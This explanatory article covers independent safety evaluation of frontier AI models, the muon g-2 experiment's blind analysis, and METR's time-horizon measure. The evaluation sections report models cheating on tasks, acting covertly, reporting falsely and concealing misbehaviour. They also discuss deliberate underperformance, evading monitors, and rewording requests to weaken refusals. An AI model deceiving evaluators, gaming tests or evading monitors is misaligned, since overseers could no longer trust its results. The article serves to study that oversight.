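# Independent evaluation of frontier AI models and its separation from developers' own accounts of them

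## What independent evaluators do and what developers let them see

Independent evaluation of frontier AI models is the testing of the most capable AI systems by organisations other than the companies that build them. These companies, usually called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test their models in-house and publish their own accounts of what each model can do and why it is safe to release. Outside organisations run their own tests or check the developer's claims, mostly on terms the developer has agreed to, because no law required developers to give them access as of autumn 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

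### One evaluation, from first access to report

On 4 November 2025 OpenAI gave METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, access to an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming. The next day METR could also read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes as it reasons before answering, and sent OpenAI a list of questions about how the company had trained the model and what it used the model for internally.

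According to its report, METR received a newer checkpoint on 7 November and OpenAI's most important answers on 10 November. On 11 November OpenAI confirmed that the newer checkpoint was the final one. The next day it warned that a bug might have distorted the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. Apart from some findings on the early checkpoint, everything METR published dates from after that warning. METR sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November.

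The main test had 170 software tasks, most of which METR had already paid skilled people to complete while being timed. METR fitted a curve to the model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 2 hours 42 minutes of human work, with a wide margin of error (75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes).

A monitor built on GPT-5 searched 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. METR's staff reviewed those 27 by hand, judged that 14 were real cheating, and marked them as failures. They also checked 81 transcripts with visible chain of thought for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, partly by hand and partly with a monitor. They found none, though they called their evidence on this point weak.

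METR concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental step beyond GPT-5, based partly on its own measurements and partly on assurances from OpenAI. Among other things, OpenAI had assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it had not trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. METR published a summary of these assurances and stated that it had assumed they were true without verifying them.

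OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the text. METR's informal understanding was that these staff would check only for confidential material, and it reported that it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

### Who tests, and for what

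*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) distinguishes evaluators by their relationship to the developer. Developers conduct first-party evaluations themselves, such as the simulated network break-ins that OpenAI runs on its models. Contractors working for the developer conduct second-party evaluations, as when a security firm is hired to attack a model before launch. Third-party evaluators are outsiders, and the report calls for them to be free of commercial and contractual entanglement with developers.

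Taken strictly, that last condition would exclude METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR did under a non-disclosure agreement. The industry uses "third-party" more loosely. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, includes confirming a developer's results, testing its claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The last of these looks much like contracting. In practice "third-party" means little more than "outside", and how independent an evaluator is depends on who pays, what it can see and what it may publish.

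One kind of test, the capability evaluation, measures what a model can do when evaluators draw out its best performance. The Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. In April 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test, according to SecureBio.

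A propensity evaluation instead measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive and covert behaviour, put GPT-5 under pressure to report false results, for example to keep an aircraft in service. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model acted covertly in 3.4% of runs when its instructions contained a mild goal and in 20.7% when they described the goal as its sole measure of success.

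Safeguard evaluations test whether the protections around a model work. SecureBio's BioTIER, for example, uses 542 biology requests, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer, and counts failures to refuse as well as unnecessary refusals.

Capability tests depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing power or further training. Much of this work goes into the harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions during a test. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's own Codex harness, its estimate of the model's time horizon fell from 2 hours 42 minutes to under an hour. The two task sets were not identical, so the size of the gap is approximate, but an evaluator with only the Codex harness would have reported a much less capable model. Poor elicitation usually makes a model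 look less capable than it is, so a safety test may miss dangerous capabilities.

The field is small, a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate that NPR quotes. These are the ones that matter most for what follows:

- METR began in 2022 as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and mainly measures how much work models can do on their own.
- Apollo Research tests whether models deceive, sabotage or hide what they are doing.
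- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models before and after release, with a strong line in hacking ability.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart and works on national-security risks in biology and computer security.
- SecureBio tests biological knowledge and the safeguards around it.
- Irregular is a security company that measures offensive hacking skills.
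- Epoch AI, a research institute, runs the mathematics test FrontierMath.
- ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning puzzles and games.

### The developer's account

The developer's account, in contrast to these measurements, is what the company states about a model's abilities, its dispositions, and why it is safe. OpenAI made a claim about ability when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's statement that Astra is "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor, is a claim about disposition.

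Most of a developer's account is in the system card, which it publishes with a model to report tests and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer goes further and argues, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. A safety case has a more formal structure. It states a specific claim, such as that a model cannot meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, and sets out the evidence, the assumptions and the conditions under which the claim holds.

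System cards also include outside evaluators' results, usually in the developer's words. The GPT-5.6 card, for example, has sections on tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. Where the evaluator has also published its own account, the two are worth comparing.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's account of SecureBio's test can be compared with SecureBio's own, and the two differ. OpenAI's system card follows SecureBio closely on most points, including the warning that the model might help experts plan something dangerous. But OpenAI wrote that the tested checkpoints had stronger guardrails than its previous leading model, while SecureBio's published summary describes their behaviour as consistent with earlier models such as GPT-5.4. SecureBio also reported that rewording a request could weaken the refusals, and that some refusals still included part of the dangerous answer. OpenAI's summary of the test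 includes neither finding. An earlier draft of SecureBio's text may explain the difference, and none of it overturns the main result, but someone who read only the system card would get a more favourable view of the safeguards.

### What the evaluator can see

At a minimum, an evaluator has access to the public interface that customers use. Anyone can test this way, and no developer can prevent publication of the results. But the tests come after release, query limits can make samples too small, and the product's safety filters hide what the underlying model could do.

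Access to a pre-release checkpoint solves the first problem but leaves some doubt about exactly what the evaluator has tested. The GPT-5.5 checkpoints that SecureBio received differed slightly from the model OpenAI released, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version.

Some evaluators get further access through a "helpful-only" version, which has not gone through the training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Access varies by evaluator. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI checkpoints with reduced refusals, while SecureBio got checkpoints with the external content filters switched off but the model's trained refusals still in place. Which version is tested can also make a large difference to the results of propensity tests. According to figures OpenAI published, GPT-5 behaved deceptively in about 4% of runs in Apollo's tests, and its helpful-only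 version did so in 28%.

Access to a model's chain of thought lets an evaluator distinguish inability to do a task from deliberate underperformance. This access allowed METR to look for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and by June 2026 METR also had the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The evidence is only as reliable as the link between the written reasoning and the model's behaviour. If a developer trains a model against unwelcome thoughts in its chain of thought, the model may learn to leave them out. Outsiders generally have to rely on the developer's assurance that it has not trained the model this way.

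A developer may also let an evaluator see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or train the model further on data the evaluator chooses. With full access, the evaluator can inspect and alter the numerical activity inside the network. This allows methods that do not rely on the model's cooperation, such as searching that activity for signs that the model is deliberately performing below its ability.

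The widest access is like an employee's and covers the developer's systems, documents and staff as well as the model. Anthropic announced the first such embedded arrangement in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture. In June, METR had explained why testing a finished model might not be enough. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour. If a later model seemed to misbehave less, it might be better behaved or better at evading the monitors, and METR judged that no ordinary pre-release evaluation could establish which.

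### Access levels, and the errors they prevent

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, turned this range into a scale in January 2026. They treat access to the model, information about the model and time as separate dimensions, and combine them into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
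| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 ("black-box") | Inputs and outputs, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions and chain of thought; filters can be switched off | Minimal: the standing instructions given to the model, topics in its training data, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also word probabilities, control over sampling and further training on the evaluator's data | Substantial: also a detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
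| AL3 ("white-box") | Also full access to internal activity and to the safety filters | Comprehensive: also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for but doesn't define. Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already provide AL2 access. They knew of no outside evaluator that had received white-box access to a proprietary model, but they relied on public information, and private arrangements may have allowed more access.

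Developers have reasons to be cautious about access. Word probabilities can help an outsider reconstruct details of a model's architecture, a leaked list of filter weaknesses would help attackers, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and confidentiality agreements.

The case for more access is that it makes evaluators less likely to miss an ability or overstate one. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about especially dangerous pathogens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions, but it scored higher than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint on those it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would put Opus 4 below 10%, which could understate its knowledge. Excluding them could overstate it, since the few questions it answered may have been easy ones. Only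 testing a version without refusals can show how much it knows. GPT-5.5 also refused so often on SecureBio's protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability.

Evaluators can overstate their findings when they lack context. If METR had seen only GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's scores and not the transcripts, it would have credited the model with tasks on which it cheated, and its time-horizon estimate would have been about 3 hours 48 minutes, an hour too long. SecureBio avoided a similar mistake about safeguards. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4 on BioTIER, but the GPT-5.4 figure included the effect of filters that were off in the GPT-5.5 test. SecureBio knew this, so it drew no conclusion about whether safety had declined.

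### How long evaluators get

Twenty business days is the minimum at every level of that scale, and the European code calls the same period appropriate for most evaluations. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, says that at least this much time is often necessary. Evaluators have usually had much less:

| Model | Evaluator | Time | Stated by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
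| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo Research, UK AISI | Under 1 week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | SecureBio, OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | SecureBio | 4 business days | NPR |

The eight days on GPT-5.5 ran from 2 to 9 April and included six weekdays. For Astra, OpenAI had agreed to five business days, and SecureBio had already cut the scope of its assessment to fit. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a longer list by miclchen, adds cases such as UK AISI's three working days on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked it, so those entries still need to be verified. Even METR's three weeks on GPT-5, the longest in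 the table, fell short of the standard. The cases involve different evaluators and tests, so they do not prove that evaluators are getting less time.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer periods can delay a release, however, and a model may change so much in a month that the evaluator tests a version the developer never ships. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice and that he expected the situation to get worse.

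Giving evaluators more time before release would not solve one problem METR raised about GPT-5. The dangers it was testing for, such as theft of the model or its use inside the company to speed up AI research, begin before release. METR noted in OpenAI's system card that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act on it would already have passed by the time its access began.

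## How physics separates measurement from theory: the muon g-2 experiment

Outside evaluators depend on AI developers for access, time and often permission to publish. In particle physics, the people who measure a quantity rarely depend in this way on the people who predict it. For example, in the muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, a US government laboratory near Chicago, a collaboration of about 200 physicists made the measurement, and a separate body, the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, agreed on the prediction to compare it with.

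### What the experiment measures

The muon is a particle like the electron but about 207 times heavier. It acts as a tiny magnet, and a number called g relates the strength of that magnet to the muon's spin. In Paul Dirac's 1928 theory, g is exactly 2 for a particle of this kind. The true value is slightly higher because "virtual" particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon affect its magnetism. Physicists call half of this excess the anomaly, a = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.00116592.

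Every kind of particle contributes to the anomaly, including any undiscovered ones. If the measured anomaly differs from a calculation that includes only the known particles, an undiscovered particle may be causing the difference.

At Fermilab, physicists sent bunches of muons into a ring-shaped magnet about 14 metres across. The magnetic field bends the muons' path into a circle and also makes their spins turn. If g were exactly 2, the spin and the path would turn at the same rate. Because g is slightly larger, the spin gains on the path at a rate proportional to the anomaly:

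ωₐ = a × (e/m) × B

Here ωₐ is the rate at which the spin gains on the muon's direction of travel, e and m are the muon's charge and mass, and B is the strength of the field. The ring separates the effect of g's small excess over 2 from the much larger effect of the 2 itself. In *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025) estimate that this makes the measurement nearly a thousand times more precise than experiments on muons at rest.

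The physicists could not observe a muon's spin directly, so they inferred it from the muon's decay. Each of these muons soon decays and releases a positron, the electron's antiparticle, and the most energetic positrons tend to fly off in the direction of the spin. Twenty-four detectors around the inside of the ring recorded the positrons' energies and arrival times. The rate of energetic positrons rose and fell about 229,077 times a second as the spins turned. The physicists found this frequency by fitting a curve to data from more than 300 billion positrons.

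The muon g-2 physicists measured the magnetic field by timing the rotation of proton spins in water, which turn about 61.8 million times a second. Dividing the muon frequency by this proton frequency gives about 0.0037073. Multiplying that ratio by two constants known from other experiments gives the anomaly.

### What the theorists predict

The prediction comes from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and of the forces between them other than gravity. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, published the Theory Initiative's current value, which is the sum of four contributions:

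| Contribution | Value (in units of 10⁻¹¹) |
| --- | --- |
| Electromagnetism | 116,584,718.8 ± 0.2 |
| Hadronic vacuum polarization | 7,045 ± 61 |
| Weak force | 154.4 ± 0.4 |
| Hadronic light-by-light scattering | 115.5 ± 9.9 |
| Total | 116,592,033 ± 62 |

Electromagnetism accounts for nearly all of the anomaly, and theorists know that part extremely well. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from hadronic vacuum polarization, the effect of virtual quarks on the electromagnetic field around the muon. This effect is hard to calculate because the force between quarks at low energies is too strong for the usual step-by-step approximations to work.

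Theorists have two ways around this. They can calculate the effect from experiments that collide electrons with positrons and count how often the collisions produce hadrons, which are particles made of quarks. Or they can use a method called lattice QCD, which simulates quarks on a computer as if space and time were a grid. The choice of method affected the comparison with experiment more than anything else did.

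### Hiding the answer from the analysts

People tend to look harder for mistakes when a result seems wrong and to stop looking when it seems right. This can pull a measurement towards the expected value even if everyone is honest. In a blind analysis, the analysts avoid this by working without knowing the final value.

Fermilab kept its analysts from knowing their result mainly by hiding the exact rate of the master clock that the detectors used to time the positrons. The clock would normally tick 40 million times a second. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) reports that it ran at a secret rate between 39.997 and 39.999 million ticks a second. The analysts could count the ticks in each turn of the muons' spin, but they could not convert that count into a value for the anomaly without knowing exactly how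 long a tick lasted.

The range of possible clock rates was 50 parts per million wide, while the experiment was meant to check a disagreement with theory of only about 2 parts per million. The analysts therefore could not tell whether their result agreed with the prediction. A second hidden clock let them check that the master clock was stable without revealing its rate.

Two scientists set the clock in March 2018, and only they were to know the setting while the experiment took data, according to Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?* They worked for Fermilab, which hosted the experiment, but did not belong to the collaboration. The acknowledgements in *Detailed Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2024) credit Greg Bock and Joe Lykken with setting and monitoring the clock. Rick Ford had joined them by the time of the final result.

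The analysts also hid their results from one another. Five teams worked on the muon frequency, each with its own secret offset in its software, so no team could adjust its answer to match another's. After others had reviewed the finished analyses, the teams switched to a common offset and compared results. The comparison exposed small problems in two analyses, and correcting them changed the values by a few parts per billion.

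The collaboration then froze the entire analysis before it learned the clock rate. Its members had to agree unanimously to this step, according to *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2*, a conference abstract.

For the first result, this happened at an online meeting on 25 February 2021. Magnetics Magazine's *Game Changer* describes how two leading members of the experiment opened an envelope containing the secret frequency and entered the number into their computers. Gizmodo reported that 170 scientists watched and that the envelope had been in a locked cabinet.

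Blind analysis does not prevent ordinary mistakes. While preparing the final result, the collaboration found three problems that affected its earlier publications, including a wrong sign in one correction. Fixing them shifted the 2021 result by 50 parts per billion and the data added in 2023 by 98. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the collaboration settled these corrections before it unblinded the new data, so it could not have chosen them to make the old and new results agree.

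### How the disagreement shrank

Fermilab was repeating an experiment done at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Brookhaven's value for the anomaly was higher than the prediction, and the gap grew to about 3.5 standard deviations as the calculations improved. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 2,000 tries. Fermilab's first result agreed with Brookhaven's and was 3.3 standard deviations above the prediction, according to *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021). Physicists usually want five standard deviations before they claim a discovery, but many hoped the gap was a sign of unknown particles.

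On 3 June 2025 Fermilab announced its final value. In the units of the table above, it is 116,592,070.5 ± 14.8, an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. Including Brookhaven's data gives a world average of 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5. The average is 38 ± 63 above the 2025 prediction, so the two agree.

The measured value had changed very little since 2021. The gap closed because the prediction rose, almost entirely due to a new estimate of hadronic vacuum polarization. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives the main part of this contribution as 6,931 ± 40 in the 2020 prediction and 7,132 ± 61 in the 2025 one. (The table's figure of 7,045 also includes smaller corrections, which are negative overall.) If the Theory Initiative had used the 2020 estimate in its 2025 prediction and changed nothing else, the gap would have been about 239, more than five times its uncertainty.

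The 2020 estimate came from electron-positron collisions. The experiments behind it disagreed somewhat, so the theorists gave it a wider margin of error. The CMD-3 experiment then published a new measurement of how often such collisions produce pairs of pions, the most important process for the estimate. This result disagreed so strongly with earlier measurements that Aliberti and colleagues saw no meaningful way to average them, and they found no scientific reason to discard any. Lattice calculations had meanwhile become much more precise. The Initiative therefore based its new estimate on these alone and gave no estimate from collisions.

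The 2025 agreement is weaker evidence for the Standard Model than it may look. The prediction is about four times less precise than the measurement, so its uncertainty could still hide a real discrepancy. Nobody has explained why the collision experiments disagree with one another. If the older experiments turn out to be right, the gap between prediction and measurement could return.

The theorists also knew much more about the answer than Fermilab's analysts did. Fermilab had published results in 2021 and 2023, so everyone working on the prediction knew roughly what value would remove the disagreement. The Initiative chose its method knowing those results, but it did limit the room for adjustment. It built its averages from papers that journals had accepted by 22 May 2025, posted its prediction on 28 May, and did not change it after Fermilab's announcement six days later.

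### Five conditions for separating measurement from theory

The muon g-2 experiment suggests five conditions that help a measurement count as an independent test of a theory, and they are also useful for judging evaluations of AI. The conditions are an interpretation of how the experiment worked, and the physicists did not list them.

1. The theorists do not control access to the object. Fermilab makes muons by firing protons at a metal target, and nobody at the Theory Initiative can withhold them. Fermilab and its funders do control the beam, and a laboratory may well hope for a discovery, which is one more reason to hide the answer from the analysts.
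2. The observers choose the question and the instrument. Theory did influence the choice of question. In most theories of unknown heavy particles, the muon is about 43,000 times more sensitive to them than the electron, and the gap at Brookhaven was a main reason to build the new experiment. But the experimenters decided how precise to be, what detectors to build and which corrections to make.
3. The observers fix their result before they compare it with the theory. The hidden clock enforced this at Fermilab.
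4. The observers can publish without the theorists' consent. The collaboration itself decided when to reveal its result, and in 2021 it published one that contradicted the prediction.
5. Other people can repeat the work. Fermilab confirmed Brookhaven's value with new detectors, although it reused Brookhaven's magnet, so the two experiments were not fully independent. A team at J-PARC, an accelerator centre in Japan, is preparing a measurement with slower muons and a smaller ring that needs no electric fields to focus the beam.

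The conditions allow theorists and experimenters to work together. The Theory Initiative's steering committee includes representatives of both the Fermilab and J-PARC experiments, and one of its members, Thomas Teubner, is an author of both the 2025 measurement and the 2025 prediction. This overlap is acceptable because a theorist in the collaboration could not learn the measured value early or change the analysis after learning it.

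### How far measurement depends on theory

Some philosophers have doubted that anyone can separate measurement from theory this cleanly. The French physicist Pierre Duhem raised the problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He imagined a laboratory visitor who sees a physicist watching a spot of light move as an iron bar swings. The physicist says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The visitor can see everything that happens but can't understand the answer without learning a good deal of electrical theory. Duhem concluded that an experiment in physics is always partly an interpretation.

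To calculate the muon's magnetic anomaly from positron counts, physicists need relativity, electromagnetism and a theory of how muons decay. They must also correct for the behaviour of the beam and for brief disturbances in the magnetic field. For the last three years of data, these corrections moved the result by 572 parts per billion, about four times its uncertainty. Hertzog and Hoferichter note that ignoring one sideways oscillation of the beam would shift the measured frequency by about 800 parts per billion.

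But the theories the experimenters use to interpret their instrument are mostly different from the one they are testing. They can work out how the beam moves without knowing the size of hadronic vacuum polarization. The measurement could therefore contradict the prediction, and in 2021 it did. A measurement would be circular only if the physicists had to assume the predicted value to get the measured one.

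Duhem also argued that a failed prediction never shows which assumption is wrong, because physicists always test many assumptions together. The 2021 gap could have come from unknown particles, an error at Fermilab or a bad estimate in the calculation. The measurement alone could not show which, but it gave theorists a strong reason to re-examine the calculation.

The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson extended the problem to perception in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He asked whether the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler would see the same thing at dawn. Tycho, who thought the sun circled the earth, would see the sun rise, while Kepler would see the horizon turn away from a stationary sun. Hanson called observation "theory-laden" because what people notice, and what they take it to be, depends on what they already believe.

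Hanson's argument shows that training and expectation affect even careful observers, but observers with different theories can still agree on a result. Tycho and Kepler could both record the minute at which the sun cleared the horizon. Blind analysis also partly answers Hanson. Fermilab's analysts needed their knowledge of how muons behave, but they didn't need to know whether their own result matched the prediction. The hidden clock prevented them from knowing, which removed the expectation most likely to bias them.

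In a related argument about machine learning in science, Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that every inference from data to a general conclusion needs background assumptions, and that researchers who try to do without them can mistake statistical artefacts for discoveries. If so, experimenters can at best make their assumptions explicit and test them. Fermilab's collaboration did this by publishing each correction with its own uncertainty, so critics can dispute one correction without rejecting the whole result.

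### From raw data to a result

In "Saving the Phenomena" (1988), James Bogen and James Woodward pointed out that theories rarely predict what instruments record. Their example was the melting point of lead. A scientist who measures it many times gets readings that vary because of small differences in the thermometer, the sample and the person reading the scale. A theory of lead explains the melting point the scientist infers from these readings, about 327 °C, but not each reading. Bogen and Woodward called the readings data and the melting point a phenomenon.

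The positron counts in the muon experiment are data, and the anomaly is the phenomenon. The Standard Model predicts the anomaly but not how many positrons hit a particular detector at a given time. So the experimenters can do most of their work, such as finding sources of error and ruling out faults, without a theory of why the anomaly has its value. This is probably the best philosophical defence of dividing the work between experimenters and theorists in the muon case.

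Inferring the phenomenon from the data still requires judgement. The five teams at Fermilab used different methods to identify positrons and fit the curve, and the share of overlapping positrons they failed to separate differed by up to a factor of ten. If their answers had depended strongly on these choices, the result would have reflected the methods as much as the muon. But all 20 values agreed within the expected statistical variation. An error in any one method is therefore unlikely to matter much, though the agreement can't rule out an error shared by all the methods.

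Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher, thought that philosophers had paid too much attention to theory. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983) he argued that experiment "has a life of its own". Scientists often discover things before any theory explains them, as William Herschel did in 1800 when he noticed that differently coloured filters let through different amounts of the sun's heat. Hacking also argued that scientists can come to trust an instrument by using it to change things and by comparing it with instruments that work on other principles. If a light microscope and an electron microscope show the same structure in a cell, it would be a strange coincidence if both produced the same illusion.

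Parts of the muon experiment fit this description well. In the first year, two faulty resistors made the beam drift. While studying the fault, the physicists found that a muon's position in the ring was related to the direction of its spin. They had to correct for this effect even after replacing the resistors. They also discovered that electrically charged plates in the ring vibrated and disturbed the magnetic field. They could not have learned of either problem from a theory of the anomaly.

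Hacking's argument still leaves a need for theory. Fermilab measured the anomaly to 127 parts per billion so that physicists could compare it with a prediction, and without one they could learn little from the result about unknown particles. But his argument does explain why physicists still use the measured value now that the 2020 prediction has been replaced, and why they can compare it with any later prediction.

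### When experimenters disagree

The sociologist Harry Collins described a harder problem in *Changing Order* (1985). Experimenters judge whether an instrument works by whether it gives the right answer, but in new research they don't yet know the right answer and need a working instrument to find it. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves around 1970. The American physicist Joseph Weber said his detector was picking up many of them, but other groups built their own detectors and found nothing. Physicists could explain the conflict by saying either that Weber's detector was faulty or that the others were not good enough. Collins argued that the dispute ended when most physicists stopped regarding Weber's claim as credible, for reasons that included reputation and persuasion as well as the experimental results.

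Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, replied that calibration can break the circle. Physicists fed artificial pulses of energy into the detectors, and the critics' method of analysis picked these up better than Weber's did. This gave evidence about the instruments that did not depend on whether gravitational waves existed. Collins answered that calibration works only if the artificial signal resembles the real one, which a determined defender can deny. Both points seem right, since calibration can make one side's position much harder to defend without forcing agreement.

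Fermilab relied on calibration in the same way. The collaboration's water-based magnetic field probe differed from a helium-based one by 1.7 standard deviations. Comparisons with probes built by the J-PARC team were inconsistent at first but later showed good agreement. The collaboration added 25 parts per billion to its uncertainty instead of accepting the later comparisons and ignoring the rest.

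The electron-positron experiments are closer to Collins's problem. Several competent groups have measured how often the same process occurs and got conflicting results, and nobody has found an error that would justify discarding any of them. Repeating the measurements has so far made the disagreement worse. The Theory Initiative set the whole method aside until someone explains the conflict, rather than choosing which groups to trust.

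One solution is to measure the quantity differently. *Run 2/3 measurement of the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2025) describes MUonE, a planned experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that would do this by scattering muons off electrons. MUonE would not count hadrons, so it should not share the faults of the experiments that do, though it could have faults of its own. If its value agreed with the lattice calculations, critics would have to explain why two such different methods were wrong by the same amount.

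## METR's time horizons: measuring the length of task a model can finish

There is no agreed definition of how capable an AI model is, and most tests give only a percentage score on one set of questions. These scores are hard to compare over the years because, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon get nearly everything right, and the harder test that replaces the old one has a different scale.

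In March 2025 METR proposed a common scale based on human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The suite it used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take a person a few seconds, and 157 come from the HCAST collection. The last five are AI research problems from RE-Bench, on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private, which makes it less likely that a model has seen them in training.

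METR then pays people to do the tasks and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has finished a task in a timed attempt, METR generally relies on an expert's estimate.

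Next, METR connects the model to a harness and adjusts the setup using a small set of practice tasks. It runs the model about six to eight times on each task in the main set, and each run either passes or fails. Software flags runs that look like cheating, and several people review the flagged runs before METR finalizes the scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. If a model's 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

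P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explains that the software finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten minutes to twenty. The logarithms are base 2, so β is the slope per doubling of task length.

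Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance falls to about 23%. The chance reaches 80% at about 2.3 doublings below the horizon, so this model's 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

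### What METR has found

METR (2026) published the first four estimates below in January 2026, when it introduced the 228-task suite. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came after a correction METR made in March, and its interval is from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
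| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In the January data, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The recent rate depends partly on which tasks METR includes. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the earlier suite of 170 tasks and 131 days with the new one. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

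In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR put the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

### Why the longest horizons are unstable

METR needs tasks that are easy for a model and tasks that are too hard for it to find where the model's success rate falls to 50%. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. If a model passes most of the long tasks, METR has little data on where its success rate drops, and a few extra passes or failures can move the estimate by many hours.

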